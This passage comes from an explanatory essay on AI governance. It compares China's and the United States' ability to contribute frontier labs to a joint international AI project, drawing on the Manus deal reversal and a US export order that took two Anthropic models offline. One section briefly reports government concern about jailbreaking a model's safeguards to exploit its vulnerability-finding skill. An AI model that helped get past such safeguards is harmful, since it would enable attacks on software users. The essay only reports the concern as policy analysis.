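# Could Beijing contribute its AI labs to a joint international project more easily than democracies could?

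## What does it mean for a country to contribute an AI lab?

A joint international AI project would be a single organisation in which several governments pool resources and share oversight to develop the most advanced AI. None exists yet. The organisations that train the most capable models, usually called frontier labs, are mostly private companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) knew of no leading AI effort run by a national government or an international body. A country that joined would therefore have to contribute a company, or the useful parts of one.

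Many people assume that China could contribute an AI lab more easily than a democracy could, because its leaders could order the lab to take part. Whether they are right depends largely on what a lab consists of and which parts of it a government can contribute by order.

### The parts of a lab

A lab's most tangible product is its model's weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. RAND, an American research institute, described weights in 2024 as the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation, since a thief who took them would gain the benefit of all the data, research and computing used to produce them. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Someone with access can do it without the cooperation of the people who trained the model. If Beijing wanted to order a contribution, weights would be the obvious place to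 start.

Many Chinese models' weights are already public, so a foreign partner would gain nothing from Beijing handing them over. In late 2026, for example, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the world's largest open model by number of parameters according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). This may change. In July 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk noted in *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese developers had begun to keep some models closed to make money from them.

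Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models, cannot be copied. A country can move the machines or, more simply, leave them in place and have them run somebody else's work. China has little compute to spare. ChinaTechNews' *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) relays an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that puts the country's AI build-out at 15% to 20% of the American level. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that when the Shanghai start-up MiniMax released its M4 model in December 2026, its founder Yan Junjie gave the model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. Any chips that Beijing assigned to a joint project would be unavailable to companies like MiniMax.

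Contributing a lab also means contributing its know-how, some of which is in code and research notes that can be copied as easily as weights. A later RAND report counts techniques for using compute more efficiently among the most valuable assets in AI. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

The rest is tacit knowledge, the skill that people and teams have but nobody has written down. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on sharing knowledge inside organisations, starts from Michael Polanyi's line that "we can know more than we can tell". Its examples include the reasons behind design decisions, the memory of past failures and a team's informal rules of thumb. In an AI lab, another example would be knowing how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. Much of this stays unshared even when nobody is hiding it,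 because people are busy and don't know which colleagues could use what they know. That makes it hard to requisition, because an engineer told to hand everything over can comply in good faith and still leave out most of what matters.

Tacit knowledge moves when people change jobs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews earlier research, including direct evidence that firms acquire technology by hiring engineers from rivals that know more. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, began assembling a start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, in October 2024. She was joined by several of the people who had led the final stages of training for GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time. OpenAI kept the model, but much of the hands-on knowledge of how to tune it left with them. The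 same paper adds that the new company may have run into early obstacles, so a strong team without the rest of a lab is probably not enough either.

That leaves ownership and customers. A state can transfer shares, patents and licences on paper, if its law allows or its courts don't object. But customers can leave, and a government can't order foreign ones to stay. This matters for China because a growing share of Chinese labs' revenue comes from abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

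Companies already split up labs along these lines. In July 2025 Google hired the leaders of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, and licensed some of its technology. The start-up Cognition then agreed to buy what remained (Tech Brew, 2025). ProMarket calls a similar deal between the chip companies Nvidia and Groq a quasi-merger, in which the buyer takes senior staff and a licence and the start-up survives as a company. Buyers may choose these deals partly to avoid a merger review, so the deals are imperfect evidence of where the value lies. Still, buyers with plenty of money have repeatedly chosen the people and a licence over the company itself. A government that acquired only the company could end up with the part those buyers left behind.

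### What a joint project would ask for

Proposals for joint projects differ a lot in what they would require of a member country, and China's supposed advantage is larger under some than others.

The proposal closest to the question is *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), which would merge a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a lab called OpenSeek. Goldstein and Salib argue that because software can be copied freely, neither power could pull ahead if each shared its best model, but neither could trust the other not to keep a better one secret. A joint lab would solve this problem as long as it was the best in the world, because each side would then know it was receiving the most advanced model. The two governments would channel their AI investment into the lab, which would train one base model and adapt it into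 a Chinese and an American version. The two countries would split the compute for running the models roughly equally.

Goldstein and Salib say almost nothing about how either government would acquire a lab. They call OpenSeek a merger of talent, knowledge and intellectual property, but they don't explain how Washington would win over OpenAI's owners or how Beijing would win over DeepSeek's founder. They instead describe recruiting people with the highest pay, the most impressive colleagues and the most resources, which is rather different from a merger. If OpenSeek simply hires people, then each government contributes money, chips and permission to leave, and Beijing's ability to command a company hardly matters.

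*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), an older proposal, asks for far more. It proposes a single secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can.) Member states would ban every other training run above a threshold, for which the paper suggests 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, and would make cloud providers enforce the ban. Staff would accept background checks, compartmentalised work and clauses against doing similar work after they left. Under this design, a country would mainly contribute a promise to shut down all other advanced AI development at home. The paper is now mostly of historical interest, because in 2023 it could still describe the field as a handful of American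 companies, and it sets aside whether the ban is politically feasible.

In the third design, the companies continue to exist and the project hires them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a coalition of mostly democratic states that would set up a body modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation, with votes in proportion to investment. This body would contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs several times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would own the resulting models, and members would agree not to train models above 10<sup>27</sup> operations without its approval. China could join, but not as a founder, on the presumption that the United States would refuse to accept it as one.

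Under this design, a democracy contributes a lab by signing a contract with it, as democratic governments routinely do with companies. The company has a reason to agree, and the government does not need to seize it. Any advantage Beijing has from being able to command its labs would matter least under this design and most under one that requires a state to take over a lab or close its rivals.

### The labs on each side

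Five independent start-ups lead the Chinese AI field. Caixin Global (2026) and *Built and Owned* (2026), by the corporate-records firm WireScreen, name the same five.

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is the Chinese AI lab best known abroad. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 out of his quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer. Asia Society describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, though the state's stake is very small. In October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion, with backing from the internet company Tencent (Peng 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

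Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was also founded in 2023. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at Carnegie Mellon in the United States. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, was founded in 2019 and grew out of Tsinghua's computer science department. It listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Caixin Global ranks it as the largest Chinese model company by revenue, with 724 million yuan in 2025.

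MiniMax, which Yan Junjie co-founded in Shanghai in 2021, listed in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu. Its 2025 revenue was $79 million. StepFun, also in Shanghai, is the least known of the five. Jiang Daxin, a veteran of Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, co-founded it in 2023, and Shanghai state investors joined its funding round in January 2026.

The big technology platforms also train their own models, and have other businesses to pay for them. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models. Tencent runs games and messaging. ByteDance owns TikTok and makes the video generator Seedance. Baidu began as a search engine, and Huawei supplies the Ascend chips that Chinese labs increasingly rely on. WireScreen found that Tencent has also invested in all five start-ups, and Alibaba in three.

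The American labs are easier to identify than the Chinese ones. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies that exist mainly to build models, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as large companies that were in other businesses first. Gul sees the frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of companies produce competitive models, including Meituan, a food-delivery firm whose LongCat 2.0 was trained without any Nvidia hardware. But all Chinese models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year in recurring revenue by Rhodium's figures, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report between them.

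A matching contribution is harder to define because the United States has three leading labs and China has five. If each country contributed one, the United States would give up a large share of its AI capability and China a much smaller share of its own. Beijing would still have several labs competing at home.

### The claim, and the questions inside it

China is often called a party-state because the Communist Party directs government bodies and also has its own channels into companies. The founding principle is that the party "leads everything", which Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* takes to cover courts, banks, universities and private firms. In AI, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes a "new national system" that mobilises state institutions, elite labs and companies together. The party does not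 always use its full control. *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how policy has shifted back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong China's leaders thought its technology and economy were.

The strongest version of the claim is that if China's top leadership decided DeepSeek would join a joint project, that decision would settle the matter. No court would side with the company against the party, no legislature would have to be persuaded, and no shareholder vote could delay the transfer. State banks could fund the move and state data centres could host it. An American president who wanted the same from Anthropic would face questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law, any of which could take years to resolve.

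*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, imagines China's General Secretary starting to nationalize AI research in mid-2026. The country's best researchers gradually merge into one collective around an invented leading lab, "DeepCent", though the merger takes a year and some Chinese companies hold back part of their compute. The American president considers nationalizing the top American lab but holds off after advisers warn that this would destroy what makes it productive. Because the scenario is fiction, it is evidence of what people find plausible, not of what Beijing can do.

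The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the idea that Beijing could nationalize its leading labs overnight "both partly true and mostly misleading". It is partly true because China has far more leverage over private companies than the United States has. It is misleading about how Beijing would use that leverage. Nationalization formally transfers a company's ownership to the state. The essay considers "state steering" a better concept for China, meaning that the state shapes what a private company does through licences, funding, contracts, party channels and informal instruction, without taking ownership. A government with so many ways to steer companies has less need to seize them. Because "compulsion is not the same as frontier performance", seizure could also drive researchers away and slow the work.

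This seems broadly right, but it rests on incentives and policy documents. There is no nationalized frontier lab to check it against, and people who follow Chinese AI closely disagree about how far Beijing would go. In *China's Mythos Moment*, four ChinaTalk contributors gave odds on what will happen once a Chinese lab matches Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding software flaws. Three put the chance that the state keeps such a model to itself at 10%, 15% and 20%. The fourth put it at 45% and thought it the most likely outcome. One of the four calls that outcome nationalization, but in their scenario the lab still looks like an ordinary company and sells weaker models to the public, which makes it a very heavy form of steering by the definitions above.

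Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether Beijing can order a lab into a joint project, whether the lab would still work once it got there, and whether Beijing would want to do it at all. The strong form of the claim is only about the first. An order is easier to give without courts, legislatures and shareholders in the way, but their absence doesn't make engineers share what they know, such as why last spring's training run failed.

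A yes to one of these three questions doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. Beijing might be able to order a transfer but end up with a lab that has lost its best people. Or it might be able to deliver a fully working lab but decline to, because the other party to the project is its main rival. China is the easier contributor only if the answer to all three questions is yes, and more clearly so than for Washington or London. Existing proposals help little with the last question. Goldstein and Salib argue that both powers would be better off sharing, which gives Beijing a reason to want a joint lab but isn't evidence that it does.

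## What can Beijing order its AI companies to do?

Beijing has considerable power over its AI companies, but nearly all of it is power to stop them or cut them off from something. The Chinese state approves their products, subsidises some of their computing, buys their services and invests in them. After the American company Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, Beijing ordered the deal undone in April 2026, and by August Manus was independent again. This doesn't show that Beijing could as easily order DeepSeek into a joint project, because the project would need the lab to keep working.

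### The levers

The party's constitution requires any workplace with three or more party members to form a branch, and large companies have full committees. In a state-owned company the committee takes part in major decisions. In a private one it has no formal vote, but it can pass on what the leadership wants and report managers who delay. In a joint project, those reports would help Beijing notice a founder who was stalling, but a party secretary is less likely to know whether a training run failed for technical reasons or for lack of effort.

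Golden shares give the state a formal say in a company. A state body buys a small stake, often around 1%, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto. State entities took board seats at some technology companies during the crackdown of 2020–2022, according to Singer and Sheehan's history of Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment. A state fund now has a vote at DeepSeek. A director with a veto can block a merger or a foreign partnership, but can't commit the company to a joint project alone, because the rest of the board has to agree and the managers have to carry it out.

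Model registration gives the state control over launches. Companies have to file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. The regulator tests how models respond to politically sensitive questions, and it can keep a model off the Chinese market or make a lab change its chatbot's answers about Taiwan. Companies filed 238 such services in 2024, up from 64 the year before, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The regulator has much less influence over what a lab researches before there is a product to file.

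Control of compute could give Beijing leverage, since every lab needs it. Nye and Sun (2026) argue in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* that state control of computing power is a large part of why companies do what the government wants. National programmes route work through state-directed data centres, and cities give start-ups vouchers for cheap or free computing if they work in favoured fields. In March 2025, Shenzhen distributed nearly 200 million yuan ($27 million) among more than 40 companies. Shanghai followed with 6 billion yuan of vouchers, which could cover the full cost of a company's compute rental.

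Nye and Sun's own figures are evidence against their claim that this is a monopoly. Shenzhen's vouchers average less than $700,000 per company, which would not pay for a frontier training run. Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, spent 1.2 billion yuan in 2019 and 2021 to stockpile about 10,000 advanced chips. Neither company depends on a city's vouchers. Still, advanced chips are scarce in China, so a lab would have a good reason to join a project if Beijing offered it a large block of them in return.

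State purchasing also works mainly as a reward. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34% in the year to September 2025, and Nye and Sun attribute much of the demand to public bodies and state-affiliated companies. Beijing could tell those customers to drop a supplier that refused to cooperate. This would hurt Alibaba more than DeepSeek, because state-owned companies can download and run DeepSeek's weights without paying it. It would also hurt Chinese labs less as they earn more of their revenue abroad.

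State funds matter most when private investors are scarce. Chinese governments set up more than 200 venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and later directed many of them to invest in AI. The Carnegie Endowment found that state-owned companies and local governments took the lead in AI projects in early 2025, when venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half from a year earlier. By October 2026, the best labs had plenty of other offers of funding. Tencent was backing DeepSeek's latest round, for example, so a state fund could not have put much pressure on DeepSeek by threatening to withhold its money.

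Officials also give instructions without putting them in a regulation or a written order. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, the authorities in Zhejiang, its home province, reportedly began to screen investors before they could meet the company's leaders. They also told headhunters to leave its staff alone. A call from the right official can make a company cancel a meeting or change a supplier, often faster than a formal rule could. Nye and Sun think that many companies now adjust their plans to the leadership's priorities before anyone tells them to, which they call "proactive alignment".

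Some of this alignment may be ordinary self-interest. DeepSeek's decision to release its models under a very permissive licence pleased Beijing, but it also won the company users around the world. More important for a joint project, Nye and Sun warn that private companies in China have often passively resisted direct orders by agreeing and then doing little. Proactive alignment helps Beijing when a company sees an advantage in going along, and a company might see none in sharing its best work with an American rival.

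Chinese law also lets the state expropriate a company in the public interest, with compensation. Short of that, Beijing's powers mostly let it stop a company from doing something, such as selling itself or launching a product. A joint project would depend much more on Beijing's ability to make a company do something and do it well. Compute, contracts and investment can help with that, but mainly as inducements, which democratic governments can offer too.

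### From the leadership to the founder

Suppose Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making body, decided that DeepSeek should take part in a joint lab with an American company. Nobody in China would openly refuse. But officials would still have to turn the decision into instructions, and several ministries could each claim the authority to do it.

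The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, would be a natural choice. It runs security reviews of foreign investment jointly with the Ministry of Commerce, which also handles technology exports. The commerce ministry would therefore probably have to approve the transfer of DeepSeek's unpublished methods, especially if the export controls it drafted in October 2026 take effect. The Cyberspace Administration would care about data and about what the joint model said to Chinese users. The Ministry of Science and Technology would have views on research, and the industry ministry runs part of the national computing network.

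These bodies compete with each other. The science ministry led AI policy from 2017, the Cyberspace Administration overtook it during the crackdown, and the NDRC gained influence once growth became the priority. A ministry's status depends partly on the order in which ministries sign a regulation, and according to the Carnegie Endowment's history, this ranking affects budgets and careers. In a joint project, each ministry could attach conditions to the part it controlled. The leadership could put one body in charge, but that body would still need data, licences and chips from the others.

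Local governments could also slow things down. They have competed for years to become AI hubs, with research parks and generous subsidies, and they tend to adapt central campaigns to their own interests. When Beijing launched "AI+", a drive to spread AI through the economy, Liaoning province responded with a plan for a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027, built around the cities of Shenyang and Dalian. Zhejiang would be unlikely to defy an order about DeepSeek, but it might carry out the order in a way that kept the staff, the data centre and the tax revenue in Hangzhou. If the American side wanted the joint lab in a neutral country, getting it there could take a lot of bargaining inside China before the founder was involved.

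Eventually an official would call in DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and he would almost certainly agree to take part. Publicly declaring support for the party's position is known in Chinese politics as *biaotai*, and Nye and Sun describe it as a condition for keeping access to subsidised compute, state contracts and permits. Liang and the officials would then negotiate how many engineers he had to send, for how long, and whether those who stayed could keep working on DeepSeek's next model. Officials would have trouble judging his claims. If he said that a particular team was indispensable in Hangzhou, the ministry might have no one who could tell whether that was true.

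Companies have won arguments like this before. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which nobody could have done. Academics objected in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied in private, and the final rules in July were considerably softer. That episode is only a partial guide, because the rules covered a whole industry and China's leaders had just discovered how far Chinese AI was behind ChatGPT. A single founder facing a personal instruction from Xi would have less room to argue, but could probably still affect the details, which would determine how useful the contribution was.

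Beijing would probably leave the company's ownership unchanged. According to the Cairo Review, even if China's leaders wanted much tighter control of a lab, they would begin with stricter licensing, compulsory government access, control over its compute and direct instructions. In a joint project, that could mean DeepSeek handing over a model and lending a team while the rest of the company carried on as before. Copying the model might take a day, but getting a useful team to a joint lab could take months and could go badly even if everyone followed orders.

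### The Manus order

Manus is an AI agent, a program that needs little supervision to carry out tasks such as market research or building an app. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company founded in 2022, developed the early version. The product came out in March 2025, and that summer the company moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

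On 29 December 2025 Manus, formally a Singaporean company, announced that it was joining the American company Meta. The companies never disclosed a price, but press estimates range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to the Associated Press report *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026), Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

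China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports, data transfers and overseas investment. In March the NDRC summoned the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a report that officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them not to leave the country. The foreign ministry said it had no information about this, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

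The order came on 27 April. The official announcement, in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is a single sentence that prohibits foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and requires the parties to revoke the deal. The NDRC gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal against a security review decision. The sale had apparently gone through by then, since Manus's website described the company as part of Meta.

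As far as the Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) can tell in *The Meta-Manus deal*, Manus is the first AI company whose foreign takeover Beijing has publicly blocked under its 2021 security review rules. He thinks officials treated Manus as Chinese despite its move to Singapore because its technology and founders came from China. He suspects they worried about losing technology, data and talent to an American rival and saw the move as an attempt to escape regulation. His account is plausible, but the NDRC never explained its decision, and Zhou is inferring its reasons from outside.

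Meta complied. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that from the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. Meta told staff in an internal memo to move existing projects elsewhere. Manus's founders were then trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback. Later that month, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) cited a report that earlier investors, including Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, would pay $2 billion for the company. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

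On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and would delete data that certain users had generated since the day of the Meta announcement, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Tencent was to become the largest shareholder, at a total price close to what Meta had paid, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the original founders were running the company again by early September. In October they raised more than $500 million in a round led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), which gives the headline figure in Singapore dollars.

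Beijing reversed the completed sale of Manus, which had moved to Singapore, to one of the richest companies in the world. Manus announced its return to independence 106 days after the order. Officials did not go to court and did not need to own shares in either company. The founders' ties to China presumably helped. Chambers argues that Beijing could undo the foreign deal because of its authority over people and business inside China, and it would have even more of that authority over a lab whose staff, offices and computers are all in Hangzhou.

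The order, however, only required Meta to give Manus back and the parties to restore the earlier arrangement as far as they could. Nobody had to build anything for the Chinese state. Private investors put up the money, and the founders went back to running their business once the sale was undone. There is no public sign that Beijing then gave Manus a research task, asked it to work with a state lab or moved its engineers anywhere.

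The restoration also didn't require Manus's staff to work against their own interests. By June, the company's annual recurring revenue had reportedly reached $400 million to $500 million, up from $100 million when Meta bought it, with some help from Meta's advertising system. Its founders got back a much larger company than they had sold. They would have been much less willing to accept an order to make their best engineers available to a foreign rival.

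Although Beijing blocked the Manus deal, the case suggests that its control is not total. The founders moved the company and sold it without waiting for permission, and none of the levers described above stopped them in time. Chambers suggests that an outright prohibition like this one often follows failed talks, because the review rules give companies several chances to explain themselves or accept conditions. It also points out that returning shares is easier than undoing data sharing or separating merged teams. Meta's engineers had about five months with Manus before the data cut-off, and no order could make them forget what they learned.

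ByteDance's reorganisation of TikTok in the United States fits the same pattern. Under pressure from Washington, ByteDance gave American investors a majority of the US business but kept control of the recommendation algorithm, whose transfer China's export rules restrict. Nye and Sun see this as evidence that ByteDance puts Beijing's wishes ahead of profit. At the least, it shows that Beijing kept valuable technology in Chinese hands during a deal it did not control. But it gives little indication of whether Beijing could have made ByteDance develop a better algorithm for someone else.

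### When Beijing tried to direct research

Beijing has tried to bring AI companies together before. In 2018, Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Lab, a research institute, to pool resources for advanced research, increasingly on large AI models. The lab describes its work as part of the "new-style whole-of-nation system" for tackling key technologies.

*China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief by the German research institute MERICS, describes the early results of this. The lab led work with Huawei on a national grid that would distribute computing power like electricity and combine different kinds of chips. Huawei also used the lab's machines to help train its PanGu language models on its own Ascend processors. The lab published a method with Baidu for training one model across several sites in the cloud, and released its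 own model, PengCheng Mind.

These results show that the Chinese state can direct money and machines towards AI research. Getting companies to work together proved harder. By May 2023 China had 79 large models, many from competing companies. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, complained in 2024 that this "battle of a hundred models" had spread computing power too thin. He wanted the state to form teams as it had for "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. His complaint suggests that Peng Cheng Lab had not brought the industry together.

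MERICS doubted that companies would set competition aside to share what they had, and also warned about infighting between government bodies and wasteful local building. The brief predates DeepSeek's breakthrough, but later events mostly support its doubt about sharing. The five start-ups that now lead the field are separate companies with separate models, and Peng Cheng Lab is not among them. Beijing offered companies a shared facility, which they used where it suited them, but it never forced them to merge, so this outcome doesn't prove that a forced merger would fail.

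DeepSeek's experience with Huawei chips is closer to an attempt to direct a frontier lab. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after the success of its R1 model that January. DeepSeek tried to train the successor, R2, on Ascend chips, but could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers helping at its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. According to the newspaper, these problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch.

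The Carnegie Endowment offered a slightly different explanation at the time, that DeepSeek might lack enough high-end chips. The two explanations are compatible, since a lab with all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have had less reason to experiment with Huawei's. The reported instruction was also encouragement, not a formal order. But the conditions for state direction were unusually good, and the training run still failed. The authorities' request served one of the leadership's priorities, the lab was famous, and the country's most important technology company sent people to help.

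Beijing did get some of what it wanted later. By February 2026 DeepSeek was giving Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon, access to its V4 model ahead of their American competitors, so they could prepare their chips for it. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. That is a real change in under two years, but it concerns inference, which is easier than training, and it came with newer chips and a great deal of engineering. A negotiator planning a joint project should probably expect a state push to bring similarly gradual progress that depends on engineers solving the problem.

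Zhipu went further, according to Nye and Sun. It trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei chips and software, and then trained GLM-5, a much larger model, on 100,000 Ascend processors. Their source for the 100,000 figure is a technology website, so it deserves some caution. Huawei's chips could therefore train a serious model. Zhipu also had its own strong reason to make them work, because the United States had put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, threatening its supply of American technology. Nye and Sun present Zhipu's use of Huawei chips as alignment with the state, but it could just as easily be that the company had few alternatives.

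### The gap between blocking and directing

Any government can block a company's plans more easily than it can order the company to build something, because blocking takes less knowledge and less cooperation. An official can forbid a sale without understanding the technology, and can find out fairly easily whether the sale went ahead. But an official who orders a lab to train the best model in the world has to rely on the lab to explain what that requires, how long it should take and why it's late. If the model disappoints, the official may never know whether the staff held back.

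Rivalry between ministries widens the gap between Beijing's ability to block companies and its ability to direct them. Any body that controls a permit can stop a company, so having more such bodies makes blocking easier. Directing a joint project would require most of them to agree and keep cooperating for years. The party-state's many channels of influence over companies are therefore less useful for running a lab than their number suggests.

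China's leaders could push AI companies much harder in an emergency. The Cairo Review lists several conditions under which they might, including a crisis over Taiwan, a lab that became indispensable but resisted guidance, and evidence that the United States had crossed a dangerous capability threshold while China still depended on private companies. Beijing would be unlikely to open a joint lab with Americans during a Taiwan crisis. Cooperation could still be possible in the other two cases, so Beijing's willingness to coerce its companies would matter most there, though it would still need good research from the people it had coerced.

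Some joint projects would mainly require Beijing to stop companies from doing something. For example, it could quickly impose the training ban that MAGIC requires by refusing registrations, restricting chips and warning founders, although foreign governments would still need some way to check for secret work. Beijing could also order a lab to hand over a copy of its weights, because officials can verify that single act. The cooperation needed for a design like OpenSeek would be harder to compel, because DeepSeek's engineers would have to work closely with people from a rival company and tell them what they know.

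There is no public case of Beijing making two leading labs pool their best teams against their wishes and getting a model as good as either could have trained alone. Such a case would leave much less reason to doubt its power to direct labs. The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military work, where state direction might have shown up first. To contribute a working lab, Beijing would probably have to offer chips, money and some say over the terms to DeepSeek, much as Washington would have to with an American company.

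## What can a democracy order its AI companies to do?

The American government can also stop an AI company at very short notice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours by sending a letter, without a judge's approval or a vote in Congress. Washington has a harder time making an unwilling lab do something, but Beijing has that problem too. Because the United States has several leading labs, a president who wants one for a joint project may only need to find a willing one.

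### The order that took Fable and Mythos offline

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two models were Anthropic's most powerful at the time. They had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable had stronger safeguards because the company offered it to the general public.

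Anthropic decided it could comply only by turning the models off for everyone. It had done so by the time Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) appeared shortly after midnight, about seven hours after the letter arrived.

The government was worried about jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Fable's safeguards were meant to keep users from using Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the letter contained no specific evidence against its account.

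The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to foreigners everywhere and to models that no export control had covered.

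The order may well have been unlawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, and applied it to all foreigners. A more basic problem is that, under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users send prompts and get answers but never see the weights or source code. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service that the export rules didn't cover.

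The government's best reply probably rests on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model, giving foreigners access to it looks more like giving them the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this argument because the rules don't treat sharing a finished program as a release of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

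The models went offline despite these doubts. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days. It had first let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

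In return, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It had earlier resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The promised cooperation was not entirely new, since Anthropic had already worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before launch. Still, a government that can shut down a company's main product is in a strong position to ask for more, perhaps including a contribution to a joint project.

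The events of 12 June show that a democracy can act against an AI company overnight. Beijing's order to undo the Manus sale came almost four months after Meta announced the deal. The comparison is uneven, though, because switching off access is easier than reversing a sale.

The same export rules could hinder a joint project. Letting Chinese engineers work with an American lab's weights would fit the definition of a release much better than answering their prompts would, so the Commerce Department could demand a licence. A president who wanted the project could have the department grant one without a new law from Congress.

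### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon tried to get Anthropic to supply Claude on terms the company had rejected. Because that demand went further than a shutdown, this dispute is better evidence of whether Washington can direct a lab.

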